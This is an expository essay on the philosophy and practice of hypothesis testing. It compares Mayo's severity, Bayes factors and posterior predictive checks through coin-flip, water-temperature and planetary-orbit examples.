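In both Fisherian and Neyman–Pearson tests, the tester must choose the null hypothesis, the statistic and the plan for collecting data before seeing the results. Fisher said that an experimenter should consider every possible result beforehand and decide without ambiguity how to interpret it. For a Neyman–Pearson test, the tester must also choose the alternative and the threshold in advance, as well as the sample size if the test needs a particular power. A Fisherian can leave out the threshold and just report the p-value.

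An error rate describes how often a whole procedure goes wrong, so it depends on what the tester would have done if the data had been different. If a tester counts heads to check whether a coin is fair, but would have gone on to count runs if the number of heads had looked ordinary, the procedure includes both tests. It rejects more fair coins than either test alone. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review by Patra and Jha (2026), makes the same point about a school district testing a reading app. If the district measures 20 outcomes and reports only the most impressive one, or checks the scores every week and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the 5 per cent error rate no longer applies. Statisticians have designed other tests that allow repeated looks at the data, but these also need a plan.

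Frequentists want hypotheses stated in advance because nobody can calculate how often a procedure goes wrong without knowing how the tester would have chosen a hypothesis from other data. This reason doesn't come from a general belief that predictions are better than explanations.

### Mayo's severity

A researcher testing one drug may not care how often the method would go wrong with a thousand others. If tests are only rules for limiting mistakes in the long run, it is unclear why the error rate should affect beliefs about this drug. Deborah Mayo, whose error statistics is the most developed current answer, argues that error rates matter in the single case because they show how capable the test was of finding a mistake if there was one.

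Under her severity requirement, data are good evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. A badly designed test may produce data that agree with a claim whether or not it is true, and such agreement is no evidence for the claim.

Mayo illustrates severity with a body of water whose mean temperature should be no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A technician takes 100 readings, which average 152. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 10, so the average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100}$, or 1 degree. The null hypothesis is that the true mean, $\mu$, is 150 or less. The one-sided p-value is about 0.02, which is good evidence that the mean is above 150, but not yet evidence that the mean is above any higher temperature.

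To find the severity for the claim that the mean is above some value $\mu_1$, Mayo calculates how often the average would have been 152 or lower if the mean were exactly $\mu_1$:

$$\text{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = P(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = \mu_1).$$

Here $\bar{X}$ is the average of the readings. The claim would also be false if the mean were below $\mu_1$, but an average of 152 or less would then be even more probable, so the formula gives the lowest probability of such an average if the claim is false.

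| Claim about the true mean | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

If the mean were 151 or less, at least 84 per cent of samples would have had an average below the observed 152, so the claim that the mean is above 151 has passed a fairly severe test. The claim that it is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. If the mean were 153, 84 per cent of samples would have had an average above 152, so the observed average is no reason to think that the mean is above 153. The severity calculation therefore shows that the p-value of 0.02 is not strong evidence of a three-degree rise.

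Mayo presents this as a way of making Popper's severe tests exact. She replaces the tester's sincerity, which Popper thought no formula could capture, with the probability that the test would have found the error. Like Popper's corroboration, severity is not a probability that the claim is true.

This works well for the water because the claim that the mean is above 151 is false only if the mean is 151 or lower, and the model gives a probability for the data at each of those values. The model might be wrong, for example if the thermometer always reads two degrees high, and Mayo says researchers have to test such assumptions separately. When the claim is a large theory, there is no list of all the ways it could be false, and so no way to calculate the probability of the data if it is.

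Mayo's treatment of general relativity shows how she deals with this. At the 1919 solar eclipse, astronomers measured how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun. One can treat the measurement as a test of the null hypothesis that the deflection is no more than 0.87 arcseconds, the amount expected from Newton's theory. Rejecting this showed that the deflection was larger, but not that Einstein's explanation was correct. Physicists had to rule out other explanations one at a time, including some that fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Mayo says that they had no stringent estimate of the deflection until radio astronomers observed quasars in the 1960s. She concludes that at any stage only some aspects of a theory have passed severe tests. This seems sensible, but it makes severity exact for claims about a parameter and a matter of judgement for theories.

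In the water example, someone who began by treating all mean temperatures as equally probable would also get 0.84, as the posterior probability that the mean is above 151. Aust and colleagues note that Jeffreys already knew of this kind of agreement between one-sided p-values and posterior probabilities. Mayo would not accept the 0.84 as a probability that the claim is true, since she assigns no prior. The severity and the posterior probability would differ if the technician had looked for a high average in twenty pools and reported only this one, because Mayo would lower the severity but the Bayesian calculation for this pool would stay the same.

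### When a test finds nothing

Researchers often treat a result that is not statistically significant as evidence that there is no effect. Fisher warned against this, writing that an experiment may disprove the null hypothesis but that the hypothesis "is never proved or established". Jeffreys thought this limit was a defect in Fisher's method. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes Jeffreys's complaint that the null hypothesis is set up "like a coconut to stand until it is hit". If the null hypothesis is a scientific law, researchers would like to be able to find evidence for it.

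Mayo replies that a failure to reject can be informative if the test had a good chance of detecting an effect. Power is a rough guide to how informative the failure is, because it gives the probability of reaching the cut-off and doesn't take the observed result into account. Severity uses that result. For the claim that an effect is smaller than some amount, severity is the probability of getting a result larger than the one observed if the effect were that big.

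The two-sided test did not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair after 60 heads. But a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads would have given more than 60 heads about 98 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence that the chance is below 0.7. It is not evidence that the chance is below 0.6, because a coin with a 0.6 chance gives more than 60 heads only 46 per cent of the time. A result of 50 heads would also have been non-significant, and the test's power against 0.6 would have been the same 46 per cent. But a coin with a 0.6 chance gives more than 50 heads about 97 per cent of the time, so 50 heads would have been good evidence that the chance is below 0.6.

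Patra and Jha recommend a related method called an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how small an effect must be to make no practical difference, then tests whether the effect is smaller than that. In their example, the school district decides before the study that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of the reading app.

These methods address the objection that a significance test can only reject a hypothesis. A researcher can use them to conclude that a coin's bias is small, but not that it is exactly zero. Mayo accepts this limit because she thinks tests should support claims about ranges of values, and she uses an exact null hypothesis only as a reference point. Jeffreys also wanted to be able to support the hypothesis that a quantity is exactly zero, because some scientific laws have that form.

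### Does severity ignore how specific a claim is?

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Mayo has lost Popper's preference for precise theories, since her requirement leaves out how risky or specific a claim is. They also say that one cannot tell whether a test is stringent without knowing the rival hypothesis. A single white swan is enough to decide between "90 per cent of swans are white" and "all swans are black", but deciding between 90 per cent and "fewer than 80 per cent" would require seeing a great many swans.

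Van Dongen and colleagues' main example changes the normal temperature of the water from 150 degrees to 100. The readings still average 152, and an ecological emergency still begins at 153. The severity for the claim that the water is above 153 degrees is still 0.16. They think this is absurd, because water more than 50 degrees hotter than normal clearly calls for action. They conclude that a theory of severe testing must take account of what is normal, and they propose a Bayesian version in which a severe test compares specific hypotheses with clearly different predictions.

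Mayo replied in 2025 that the normal temperature does matter in her account, because it is the null hypothesis and so part of the test statistic. If it were 100, an average of 152 would be 52 standard errors too high by the example's own figures (she says 50), and she would suspect a broken thermometer. She also objects to treating the reading as evidence for 153 just because it fits 153 much better than 100. It also fits 154 much better than 100, and the comparison leaves out the temperatures between 100 and 153, some of which fit better still. She sees the same problem in the swan example, where one white swan rules out "all swans are black" but does not show whether 90 per cent of swans are white or 30 per cent.

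Van Dongen and colleagues are right that the formula for severity does not contain the normal temperature, and that putting it in the test statistic does not change the 0.16. But their example doesn't show that 0.16 is wrong. The water needs attention because it is far above 100 degrees and close to 153, and both claims pass with high severity. Whether to act on a 152-degree reading also depends on how bad an emergency would be, and Mayo treats that question as separate from the evidence.

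Their complaint about specificity is harder to dismiss. Mayo replies that a claim is risky only in relation to a test, and that error probabilities already measure the risk. A more precise test can indeed support a more precise claim. With 10,000 readings instead of 100, the standard error would be 0.1, and an average of 152 would support "above 151.8" as strongly as the original readings supported "above 150". But for any given set of readings, the vaguer claim always has the higher severity, as the table shows for "above 150" and "above 151". Scoring claims by severity alone would therefore reward people for saying less, which was Popper's complaint about high probability. A claim that the mean is exactly 152 could not pass a severe test at all, because a mean of 152.001 would make the claim false but would almost always produce data that fit it just as well.

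## The case for Bayes factors

A significance test can reject the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair but cannot support it, and some researchers need that support. *A Conversation with Robert E. Kass* (Behseta, 2019) describes how Kass, a statistician, came across this problem as a graduate student. A biologist studying strains of the bacterium *E. coli* was looking for a case where two genes acted independently. In one strain, a test of independence gave the non-significant result he wanted, but he remembered from a statistics class that nobody can prove a null hypothesis. Kass thought of making dependence the null hypothesis instead, but to calculate a p-value he then had to know how strong the dependence would be. He didn't know, so he put weights on the different possible strengths. He later realised that he had been reinventing the Bayesian approach to testing hypotheses.

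### Averaging over the possible biases

If a coin is fair, the probability of 60 heads in 100 flips is 0.0108. We can't calculate this probability for the hypothesis "the coin is biased" until we specify how probable each bias is. Suppose a biased coin is equally likely to have a $\theta$ of 0.6 or 0.7. The probability of 60 heads is about 0.081 if $\theta$ is 0.6 and 0.008 if it is 0.7, so the probability under this version of the hypothesis is their average, about 0.045.

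If $\theta$ can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the average of two numbers. For a hypothesis $H$ with parameter prior $\pi(\theta \mid H)$, the marginal likelihood is

$$P(D \mid H) = \int P(D \mid \theta, H)\,\pi(\theta \mid H)\,d\theta.$$

A hypothesis therefore gets little credit for including one value that fits well if it also includes many that fit badly. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

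$$B_{10} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)}.$$

A Bayes factor above 1 favours $H_1$ and one below 1 favours $H_0$. A simple hypothesis needs no averaging, because it has only one likelihood. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, give the example of radioactive decay, where quantum mechanics fixes the whole distribution.

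Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Alexander Etz and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers suggest that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane may have prompted him by working out a similar calculation first. The statistician I. J. Good later gave the method its name, and said that Alan Turing had called it the "factor".

### Sixty heads against three alternatives

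Suppose first that a biased coin could have any chance of heads from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Then every number of heads from 0 to 100 is also equally likely, and 60 heads has a probability of 1/101, or 0.0099. This is slightly less than the 0.0108 for a fair coin, so the result favours the fair coin by about 1.1 to 1. Jeffreys used this alternative himself. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Theory of Probability revisited*, give his formula for $x$ heads in $n$ flips when the null hypothesis is that the chance of heads is $p_0$:

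$$B_{01} = \frac{(n+1)!}{x!\,(n-x)!}\,p_0^{x}(1-p_0)^{n-x}.$$

Here $B_{01}$ is the Bayes factor turned upside down, so a value above 1 favours the null hypothesis.

Suppose that anyone who doctors a coin makes it favour heads, and can't push the chance of heads above 0.7. If all values from 0.5 to 0.7 are equally likely, the average probability of 60 heads rises to 0.0476, because the alternative no longer includes values such as 0.1 and 0.9. The result now favours a biased coin by about 4.4 to 1. If the alternative is instead that the chance is exactly 0.6, the probability is 0.0812 and the Bayes factor is about 7.5.

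| Alternative to the fair coin | Probability of 60 heads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.0099 | 1.1 to 1 for the fair coin |
| Any chance from 0.5 to 0.7, equally likely | 0.0476 | 4.4 to 1 against the fair coin |
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.0812 | 7.5 to 1 against the fair coin |

No alternative in this model can be favored by more than 7.5 to 1, since 60 heads is most probable when the chance of heads is 0.6. The ratio against an alternative has no upper limit, and one such as "the chance of heads is 0.1" would do extremely badly.

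The flips are the same in all three rows, so the question "what is the evidence that this coin is biased?" is incomplete. Jeffreys wrote in the preface to *Theory of Probability* (1939) that people sometimes find it paradoxical that the answer depends on the question as well as on the observations, but that "it should be a platitude" (quoted in White, *The Answer Depends on the Question*).

Morey and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary teams studying whether men and women have the same average working memory. Both teams compare "no difference" with "some difference", using data from 40 men and 40 women. Team A's prior for the size of a difference has a single peak at zero. Team B thinks any real difference would be moderate, so its prior has two peaks, one on each side of zero. If the observed difference is 0.2 standard deviations, Team A finds evidence of about 3 to 1 for equality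 and Team B about 4 to 1. Morey and colleagues say neither team is mistaken, because the teams asked slightly different questions.

Their teams agree on which hypothesis did better, but with the coin, the first two alternatives give opposite verdicts. A reader therefore needs to know whether a reasonable change in the prior would reverse the conclusion. In their widely cited review *Bayes Factors* (1995), Kass and Raftery advised researchers to check this. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes a way to do so for process tracing, a method for working out what caused a particular event, such as a leader's rise to power. In its example, the Bayes factor is 20.67 with uniform weights but only 2.73 with the weights that most favour the rival explanation. Because 2.73 is still above 1, no weights would make the rival predict the evidence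 better.

### The prior that enters and the prior that does not

The three alternatives differ in their parameter priors. None of the calculations used a model prior, the probability before seeing the data that the coin was biased. The model prior is used afterwards, when someone multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor. Suppose the alternative is that the chance of heads is exactly 0.6. Someone who thought this as likely as a fair coin should now give it a probability of about 88 per cent. Someone who gave it one chance in ten should now give it about 45 per cent, and someone who gave it one chance in a thousand should still give it less than 1 per cent.

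These people still disagree about the coin, but each of them multiplied their odds by 7.5, so they can agree on how strong the evidence is. Dienes favors reporting Bayes factors because the data should change everyone's odds by the same factor. But the factor is the same only if readers accept the same parameter prior. A reader who thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely should multiply their odds by 0.9 instead.

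When Jeffreys wanted a posterior probability, he chose a model prior that gave half the probability to the exact value in the null hypothesis and spread the other half over the possible alternatives. Without the half on the exact value, the method could not support that value. For example, if the prior for the chance of heads, $\theta$, is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that $\theta$ is exactly one half is zero, and no number of flips can raise it. Jeffreys and Wrinch dealt with universal laws in the same way.

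### Evidence for a null hypothesis

*The Importance of Jeffreys's Legacy* (Kass, 2009) quotes the preface to *Theory of Probability*, in which Jeffreys criticised some scientists, including physicists, for the fallacy of saying that observations had definitely proved a hypothesis. He also criticised most statisticians, who seemed to use observations for rejecting hypotheses, "but in no case for supporting them". He said that following the statisticians' attitude consistently would make all inductive inference guesswork.

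Jeffreys's own method could provide evidence for a hypothesis as well as against it. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935), he compared the proportions of two populations that have some property. He gave equal prior probabilities to the proportions being the same and being different, and treated all possible proportions as equally likely. If half of each sample has the property, the odds that the proportions are the same rise from even to about 5.7 to 1 with 100 individuals in each sample, and to 178 to 1 with 100,000. The evidence for equality therefore grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the sample size. When the proportions actually differ, the evidence against equality grows much faster.

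Morey and colleagues give a more philosophical argument for comparing hypotheses. They define the evidence in data as the effect the data should have on our beliefs about the hypotheses. A result that every hypothesis under consideration predicted equally well therefore gives no reason to prefer any of them, however improbable it was. They also think it right that a vague hypothesis, such as "the population mean is not 100", cannot gain or lose support until someone says what it predicts.

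For Dienes, the main practical advantage of a Bayes factor is that it can distinguish between evidence for an effect, evidence for no effect, and not much evidence either way. A large p-value doesn't distinguish between the last two. For example, in a two-sided test of whether a coin is fair, neither 50 nor 60 heads in 100 flips is significant at the 0.05 level. If the alternative is that any chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 50 heads favours the fair coin by 8 to 1, which is moderately good evidence that it is fair. 60 heads favours it by only 1.1 to 1, which is very little evidence either way.

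Researchers often treat a non-significant result as support for a null hypothesis. Dienes found that 32 of the 34 articles in the April 2014 issue of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* did this without giving any other grounds. He also mentions the antidepressant paroxetine. Its original assessment reported no increased risk of suicide in children because the increase was not significant, but later work showed that there was a risk.

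Dienes doesn't think power solves this problem, because power doesn't depend on the result. Suppose somebody flips a coin 300 times to decide whether its chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level has about 93 per cent power to detect a chance of 0.6. The coin lands heads 165 times, halfway between the 150 expected if the chance is 0.5 and the 180 expected if it is 0.6. The p-value is about 0.09, so the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, despite its high power. Yet the Bayes factor is only about 1.04 in favour of that hypothesis, because the result is almost equally probable under both.

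This objection doesn't apply to Mayo's severity. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads would give more than 165 heads about 96 per cent of the time, so the result is good evidence that the chance is below 0.6. This doesn't contradict the Bayes factor, because the chance may be 0.55, which neither hypothesis allowed.

A replication that Dienes discusses has the same pattern. Psychologists had reported that one experimental condition caused 4.8 per cent more errors than another and slowed people by 37 milliseconds. A second team repeated the experiment with a power of well over 95 per cent to detect the difference in errors. It found differences of 1.4 per cent in errors and 0.2 milliseconds in speed, neither significant. Dienes calculated Bayes factors of 0.79 for errors and 0.19 for speed. The first is close to 1, so the data barely distinguish between an effect and no effect. The second favours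 no effect on speed by about 5 to 1.

To get these numbers, Dienes had to say what size of effect the theory predicted. In *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, Dienes and Mclatchie (2017) explain a simple rule for replications. Researchers assume that the effect goes in the original direction, that small effects are more likely than large ones, and that the effect is unlikely to be more than about twice the size first reported. Dienes and Mclatchie compare this rule to Popper's auxiliary assumptions. Other researchers can criticise it, and may have a better idea of what the theory predicts.

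One study asked 53 people to hold a hot or cold pack and then choose a treat for themselves or for a friend. Of those who held the cold pack, 75 per cent chose the treat for themselves, compared with 46 per cent of those who held the hot one. A replication with 861 people found a small difference in the opposite direction, with a p-value of 0.06. The Bayes factor was 0.04, which means the replication data were about 25 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the kind originally reported.

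Evidence for a null hypothesis, like evidence for an effect, depends on the alternative. The 50 heads favour a fair coin by 8 to 1 if a biased coin could have any chance of heads, but only by about 3 to 1 if its chance is between 0.5 and 0.7. If the alternative is a chance between 0.49 and 0.51, the Bayes factor is almost exactly 1. A Bayes factor can therefore support the claim that a coin is exactly fair over the claim that it has a sizeable bias, but supporting exact fairness over a tiny bias would take an enormous number of flips.

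### Jeffreys's scale

Jeffreys gave verbal labels to strengths of evidence, with boundaries at half-powers of ten in the Bayes factor. The same labels apply to evidence for the null hypothesis if one takes its reciprocal.

| Bayes factor | Jeffreys's label |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Barely worth mentioning |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 32 | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong |
| Over 100 | Decisive |

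The evidence from 60 heads is barely worth mentioning against the first alternative, and substantial against the other two.

These boundaries are conventions. *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors* (2022) compares several scales and concludes that none of them is objective. Kass and Raftery put their boundaries at about 3, 20 and 150, so a Bayes factor of 120 is decisive for Jeffreys but only strong for them. Royall, the likelihoodist, based his on draws of coloured balls, judging three black balls in a row (a ratio of 8) to be fairly strong evidence and five in a row (a ratio of 32) to be strong. Dienes and Mclatchie use 3 as a rough guide, partly because it often corresponds to a result just significant at the 0.05 level when the effect is about as large as expected. They note that others have suggested 6 or 10.

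*How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's scale and denies that a given Bayes factor represents the same strength of evidence in every problem. *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison* (2012), a study by cosmologists, found that the scale could lead to the wrong model. In one test it rejected the true model in favour of simple polynomials, and in another it failed to rule out a model with 14 parameters against one with 4. The study attributes these failures to the fixed thresholds and does not object to the Bayes factor as a ratio of probabilities. Reporting only the ratio, such as "7.5 to 1", avoids the problem of labels, but readers may then have little idea how strong the evidence is.

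### Calculating a Bayes factor

The coin is unusual in that one can do the integral by hand. For most models researchers need a shortcut or an approximation.

The Savage–Dickey ratio gives the Bayes factor when the null hypothesis fixes one parameter of the alternative at a particular value. It is the posterior density at that value divided by the prior density there, both under the alternative. If every chance of heads is equally likely beforehand, the prior density at one half is 1. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior density there is 1.1, so the Bayes factor is 1.1 in favour of the fair coin.

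The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, uses only the likelihood at the best-fitting values and a penalty for each free parameter that grows with the sample size. For the coin, we divide the best possible ratio of 7.5 by the square root of 100, which gives 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Jeffreys had a similar approximation. Aust and colleagues show that when the p-value is below 0.10, a Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis is roughly three times the p-value times the square root of the sample size, for a parameter prior with about as much information as one observation. They compared this approximation with standard Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests, and the error was larger than a factor of three only in very small samples. Jeffreys thought an error of that size would seldom matter.

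Cosmologists often compute marginal likelihoods with nested sampling, a method John Skilling introduced in 2004 that can handle models with many parameters. A computer draws a set of points from the parameter prior, then repeatedly discards the point with the lowest likelihood and draws a replacement with a higher likelihood. Each step shrinks the remaining part of the prior by a roughly known fraction, so the computer can add up the marginal likelihood as it goes.

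### Bayesians who do not use them

Kass co-wrote one of the most cited papers on Bayes factors, but he rarely uses them. In 2009 he wrote that he had yet to find a good application for them, and that hardly anyone in his own field, neuroscience, tested hypotheses with them. His main objection was that the effect of the parameter prior doesn't disappear as the data accumulate. Suppose two people are testing whether a coin is fair. One thinks that if it is biased, its chance of heads is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the other thinks between 0.5 and 0.9. After 60 heads in 100 flips, their Bayes factors against the fair coin are about 4.4 and 2.2. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips they are about 108 million and 54 million, so one is still twice the other. Kass accepts that some evidence is decisive under any sensible prior, and here the difference has no practical effect, but it matters when the evidence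 is weaker.

Kass told Behseta that early in his career he had used Jeffreys's approach on a problem with many parameters and got "astronomical odds on the null", which made no sense. He concluded that without data relevant to the alternative, a Bayes factor will be "somewhat arbitrary". He rejects the routine use of Bayes factors but accepts the main argument for them, that there is no other good way to get evidence in favour of a null hypothesis.

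Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote a standard textbook on Bayesian statistics, is more hostile. "I generally hate Bayes factors myself," Gelman (2017) wrote on his blog. When a reader asked what he would prefer as a measure of the weight of evidence, another reader replied that wanting such a statistic doesn't mean a good one exists.

Morey and colleagues discuss two of the objections to Bayes factors that Gelman has raised with coauthors. He and Donald Rubin pointed out that the model with the highest Bayes factor may still fit the data badly. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 times in 100 flips, and we compare only two hypotheses, that its chance of heads is 0.5 and that it is 0.6. The Bayes factor favours 0.6 by about 1.4 million to 1, although a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads would land heads 90 or more times in only about 2 of every 100 billion sets of 100 flips. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi objected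 that people who use Bayes factors implicitly assume that one of the models is true.

Morey and colleagues accept the first point and reply that researchers should use a Bayes factor to compare models, without assuming that the better model is good enough to keep. They answer the second by saying that statistical models are simplifications, which can be useful to compare even if none is literally true. But a researcher who has only the Bayes factor of 1.4 million cannot tell from it that both hypotheses about the coin are hopeless.

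## Rejecting a model when no rival has been stated

A statistician can simulate both hypotheses and find that neither produces anything like 90 heads in 100 flips. Both then need replacing, even if nobody has thought of a better hypothesis.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) make testing a model without a stated rival central to Bayesian statistics. They use Bayes' rule to estimate the unknown quantities within a model, then try to refute the whole model, including the prior, by comparing its predictions with data. They credit the approach to George Box, Donald Rubin and other statisticians, and admit that it is a minority view.

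In the majority view, which Gelman and Shalizi call "the usual story", a Bayesian lists the possible models, gives each a prior probability and updates those probabilities using the data. They object that in social science every model on the list is false, and that they can always think of more models later. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that had some to begin with, so a Bayesian who has left out the truth will never come to believe it. Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how probable it makes the data.

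Suppose a coin alternates perfectly between heads and tails, but the model assumes that the flips are independent and that each has the same unknown chance of heads, $\theta$. After a large number of flips, $n$, the posterior density is roughly proportional to

$$p(\theta)\,e^{-n[d(\theta)-d^*]},$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior, $d(\theta)$ measures how badly $\theta$ predicts each flip on average, and $d^*$ is the lowest value of $d(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. Here the best value of $\theta$ is one half. After 1,000 flips, the data favour it over 0.6 by about 700 million to 1. The statistician becomes more and more certain that the chance of heads is close to one half, and the posterior distribution gives no hint that the next flip is completely predictable.

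### Checking a coin that alternates too often

A posterior predictive check can reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose 100 flips give 50 heads, and the result differs from the previous flip 65 times. The model again assumes that the flips are independent and the chance of heads is constant, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand.

The first step is to fit the model. Bayes' rule gives a posterior distribution for $\theta$ centred on 0.5, with about 95 per cent of the probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Next, a computer draws a value of $\theta$ from this distribution and simulates 100 flips with that chance of heads. It does this 10,000 times, drawing a new $\theta$ each time. The simulated data sets, written $y^{\text{rep}}$ for "replicated", come from the distribution

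$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta,$$

where $y$ is the observed data.

The statistician then chooses a statistic $T$ and compares its value in the real data with its values in the simulated data. Here $T$ is the number of changes of face. The simulated sets have about 49 changes on average, and most have between 39 and 59. The last step is to find the tail probability,

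$$P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big) \approx 0.001.$$

Only about 10 of the 10,000 simulated sets have 65 or more changes. The model rarely produces data like these, so the flips are probably not independent.

The choice of statistic matters here, as it does with Gillies's rule. A check based on the number of heads would have found nothing wrong. A high tail probability shows only that the model can reproduce one feature of the data. Gelman and Shalizi agree with Mayo that a high value supports the model only if the check would probably have given a lower one had the model been wrong.

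In their own work, Gelman and Shalizi usually compare graphs instead of calculating tail probabilities. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. Their first model assumed that redistricting shifted the bias by the same amount whatever it had been before. When they plotted the data, they saw that past bias predicted later bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. They then fitted a model that allowed for this difference and found that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias, whichever party it had favoured. Gelman and Shalizi say that the graph refuted the first model before anyone had specified the second.

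They use these checks to find out where a model fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about. They already assume that the model is false and that enough data would show it. A tiny tail probability for an unimportant feature of the data need not worry them.

### Checks before and after fitting

Box's version, the prior predictive check, simulates data from the model before fitting it. Suppose someone's prior for a coin is as informative as 50 heads in 100 earlier flips, and the coin then lands heads 75 times in 100. Before fitting, the model gives 75 heads or more a probability of about 0.0002, so the check shows that the prior and the data conflict. After fitting, the posterior mean of $\theta$ is 0.625 and the posterior predictive probability of 75 heads or more is about 0.02, which makes the conflict look much less serious.

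Critics complain that posterior predictive checks use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Fitting brings the model's predictions closer to the data, so the check may have little power. In the extreme case, if all values of $\theta$ are equally likely beforehand, about half of the simulated data sets will have at least as many heads as the real one, almost regardless of how many heads were observed.

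The complaint matters less for the number of changes of face, because fitting $\theta$ adapts the model to the number of heads but hardly at all to their order. The 65 changes therefore remain surprising. Mayo (2013), commenting on Gelman and Shalizi's paper, makes the general point that using data twice is a problem only if it alters the test's error probabilities.

Prior predictive checks avoid using the data twice, but a vague prior can make them almost useless. With the uniform prior, every number of heads in 100 tosses is equally probable, so even 100 heads has a tail probability of about 1 per cent. Gelman and Shalizi leave the dispute over the best kind of check to others, but point out that everyone involved wants to be able to reject a Bayesian model without a specific alternative.

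### Neptune and Mercury

The opposing view is that a theory should be given up only for a better one. Costa attributes this view to Jeffreys and Jaynes, and argues that it makes Popper's idea of falsification precise. On this view, data that are improbable under a theory are only an anomaly until some rival makes them more probable. Gelman and Shalizi also claim Jaynes as an influence, because he stressed how much people learn when a model fails to fit. Jaynes could consistently hold both views, since a bad fit may be a reason to look for a new theory without yet being a reason to abandon the old one.

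Costa uses Jaynes's analysis of the discovery of Neptune to show how an anomaly can leave a theory unharmed. Let $y_i$ be the difference between the observed and calculated positions of Uranus on the $i$-th occasion. If there is an unknown planet, its pull should produce a particular pattern of differences, $g_i$, so that

$$y_i = A g_i + \text{error},$$

where $A$ is the strength of the effect. If there is no planet, $A$ is zero and the differences are just errors of measurement. With a bell-shaped prior for $A$ centred on zero, the Bayes factor in favour of a planet is

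$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{z^2}{2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the estimated strength of the effect divided by its standard error, and $\lambda$ is larger when the prior allows for stronger effects or the data measure them more precisely. If $\lambda$ is 100, a $z$ of 2 gives a Bayes factor of about 0.7, which is slightly against the planet, but a $z$ of 6 gives about 5.5 million in its favour. Costa reports that Jaynes concluded the evidence made a new planet virtually certain before Johann Galle saw it in 1846.

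However, both hypotheses in this calculation assume Newton's law of gravity. The Bayes factor shows that a planet explained the anomaly much better than errors did, but it doesn't compare Newton's law with a different law. Astronomers kept Newton's theory because they found an explanation consistent with it, and then found the planet.

Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, so its closest point to the Sun advances by about 5,599 arcseconds per century as seen from Earth. Astronomers could explain all but about 43 of these. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) describes several attempts to account for the rest. Astronomers proposed a planet that nobody could find, a ring of matter around the Sun, a slight flattening of the Sun, and a law of gravity with an exponent not exactly equal to 2. Each proposal contained a quantity that its supporters could adjust to fit the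 observations.

Jefferys and Berger combine these proposals into a "fudged Newtonian" theory and compare it with general relativity, using a measurement published in 1921. The unexplained advance was 41.6 arcseconds per century, with a standard deviation of 2.0. General relativity predicted 42.9 and had no adjustable parameters. For the fudged theory, Jefferys and Berger use a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because an effect much larger than 100 would have noticeably disturbed other planets.

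| Theory | Predicted advance | Standard deviation, including measurement error | Probability density at 41.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 42.9 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Fudged Newton | 0 | 50.04 | 0.0056 |

The Bayes factor is 28.6 in favour of general relativity. Choosing a standard deviation other than 50 would not have brought it below 27.76, and any other prior that is symmetric around zero and gives less probability to larger effects would still give a factor of at least about 15. The measurement came from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity and believed in the ring of matter. Jeffreys replied to him in the same year that there was not enough matter for such a ring, but did not use a Bayesian argument.

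A predictive check would have given reason enough to reject the unadjusted version of Newton's theory without considering general relativity, because that version predicted no unexplained advance and was wrong by 20.8 standard deviations. But the check would find nothing wrong with the fudged version, because the observed advance of 41.6 is less than one standard deviation from the centre of its predictions. One has to compare the theories to see that general relativity made a much riskier prediction and predicted the result much better.

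Costa also includes the failed searches for the planet, and gets a Bayes factor above $10^{17}$. Its exact size means little, because it depends on treating the searches as a measurement with an error of 5 arcseconds and on the extreme tail of a bell curve. But the calculation does show why proposing a new planet to save the theory worked for Uranus and failed for Mercury, since other observations supported the first planet and counted heavily against the second.

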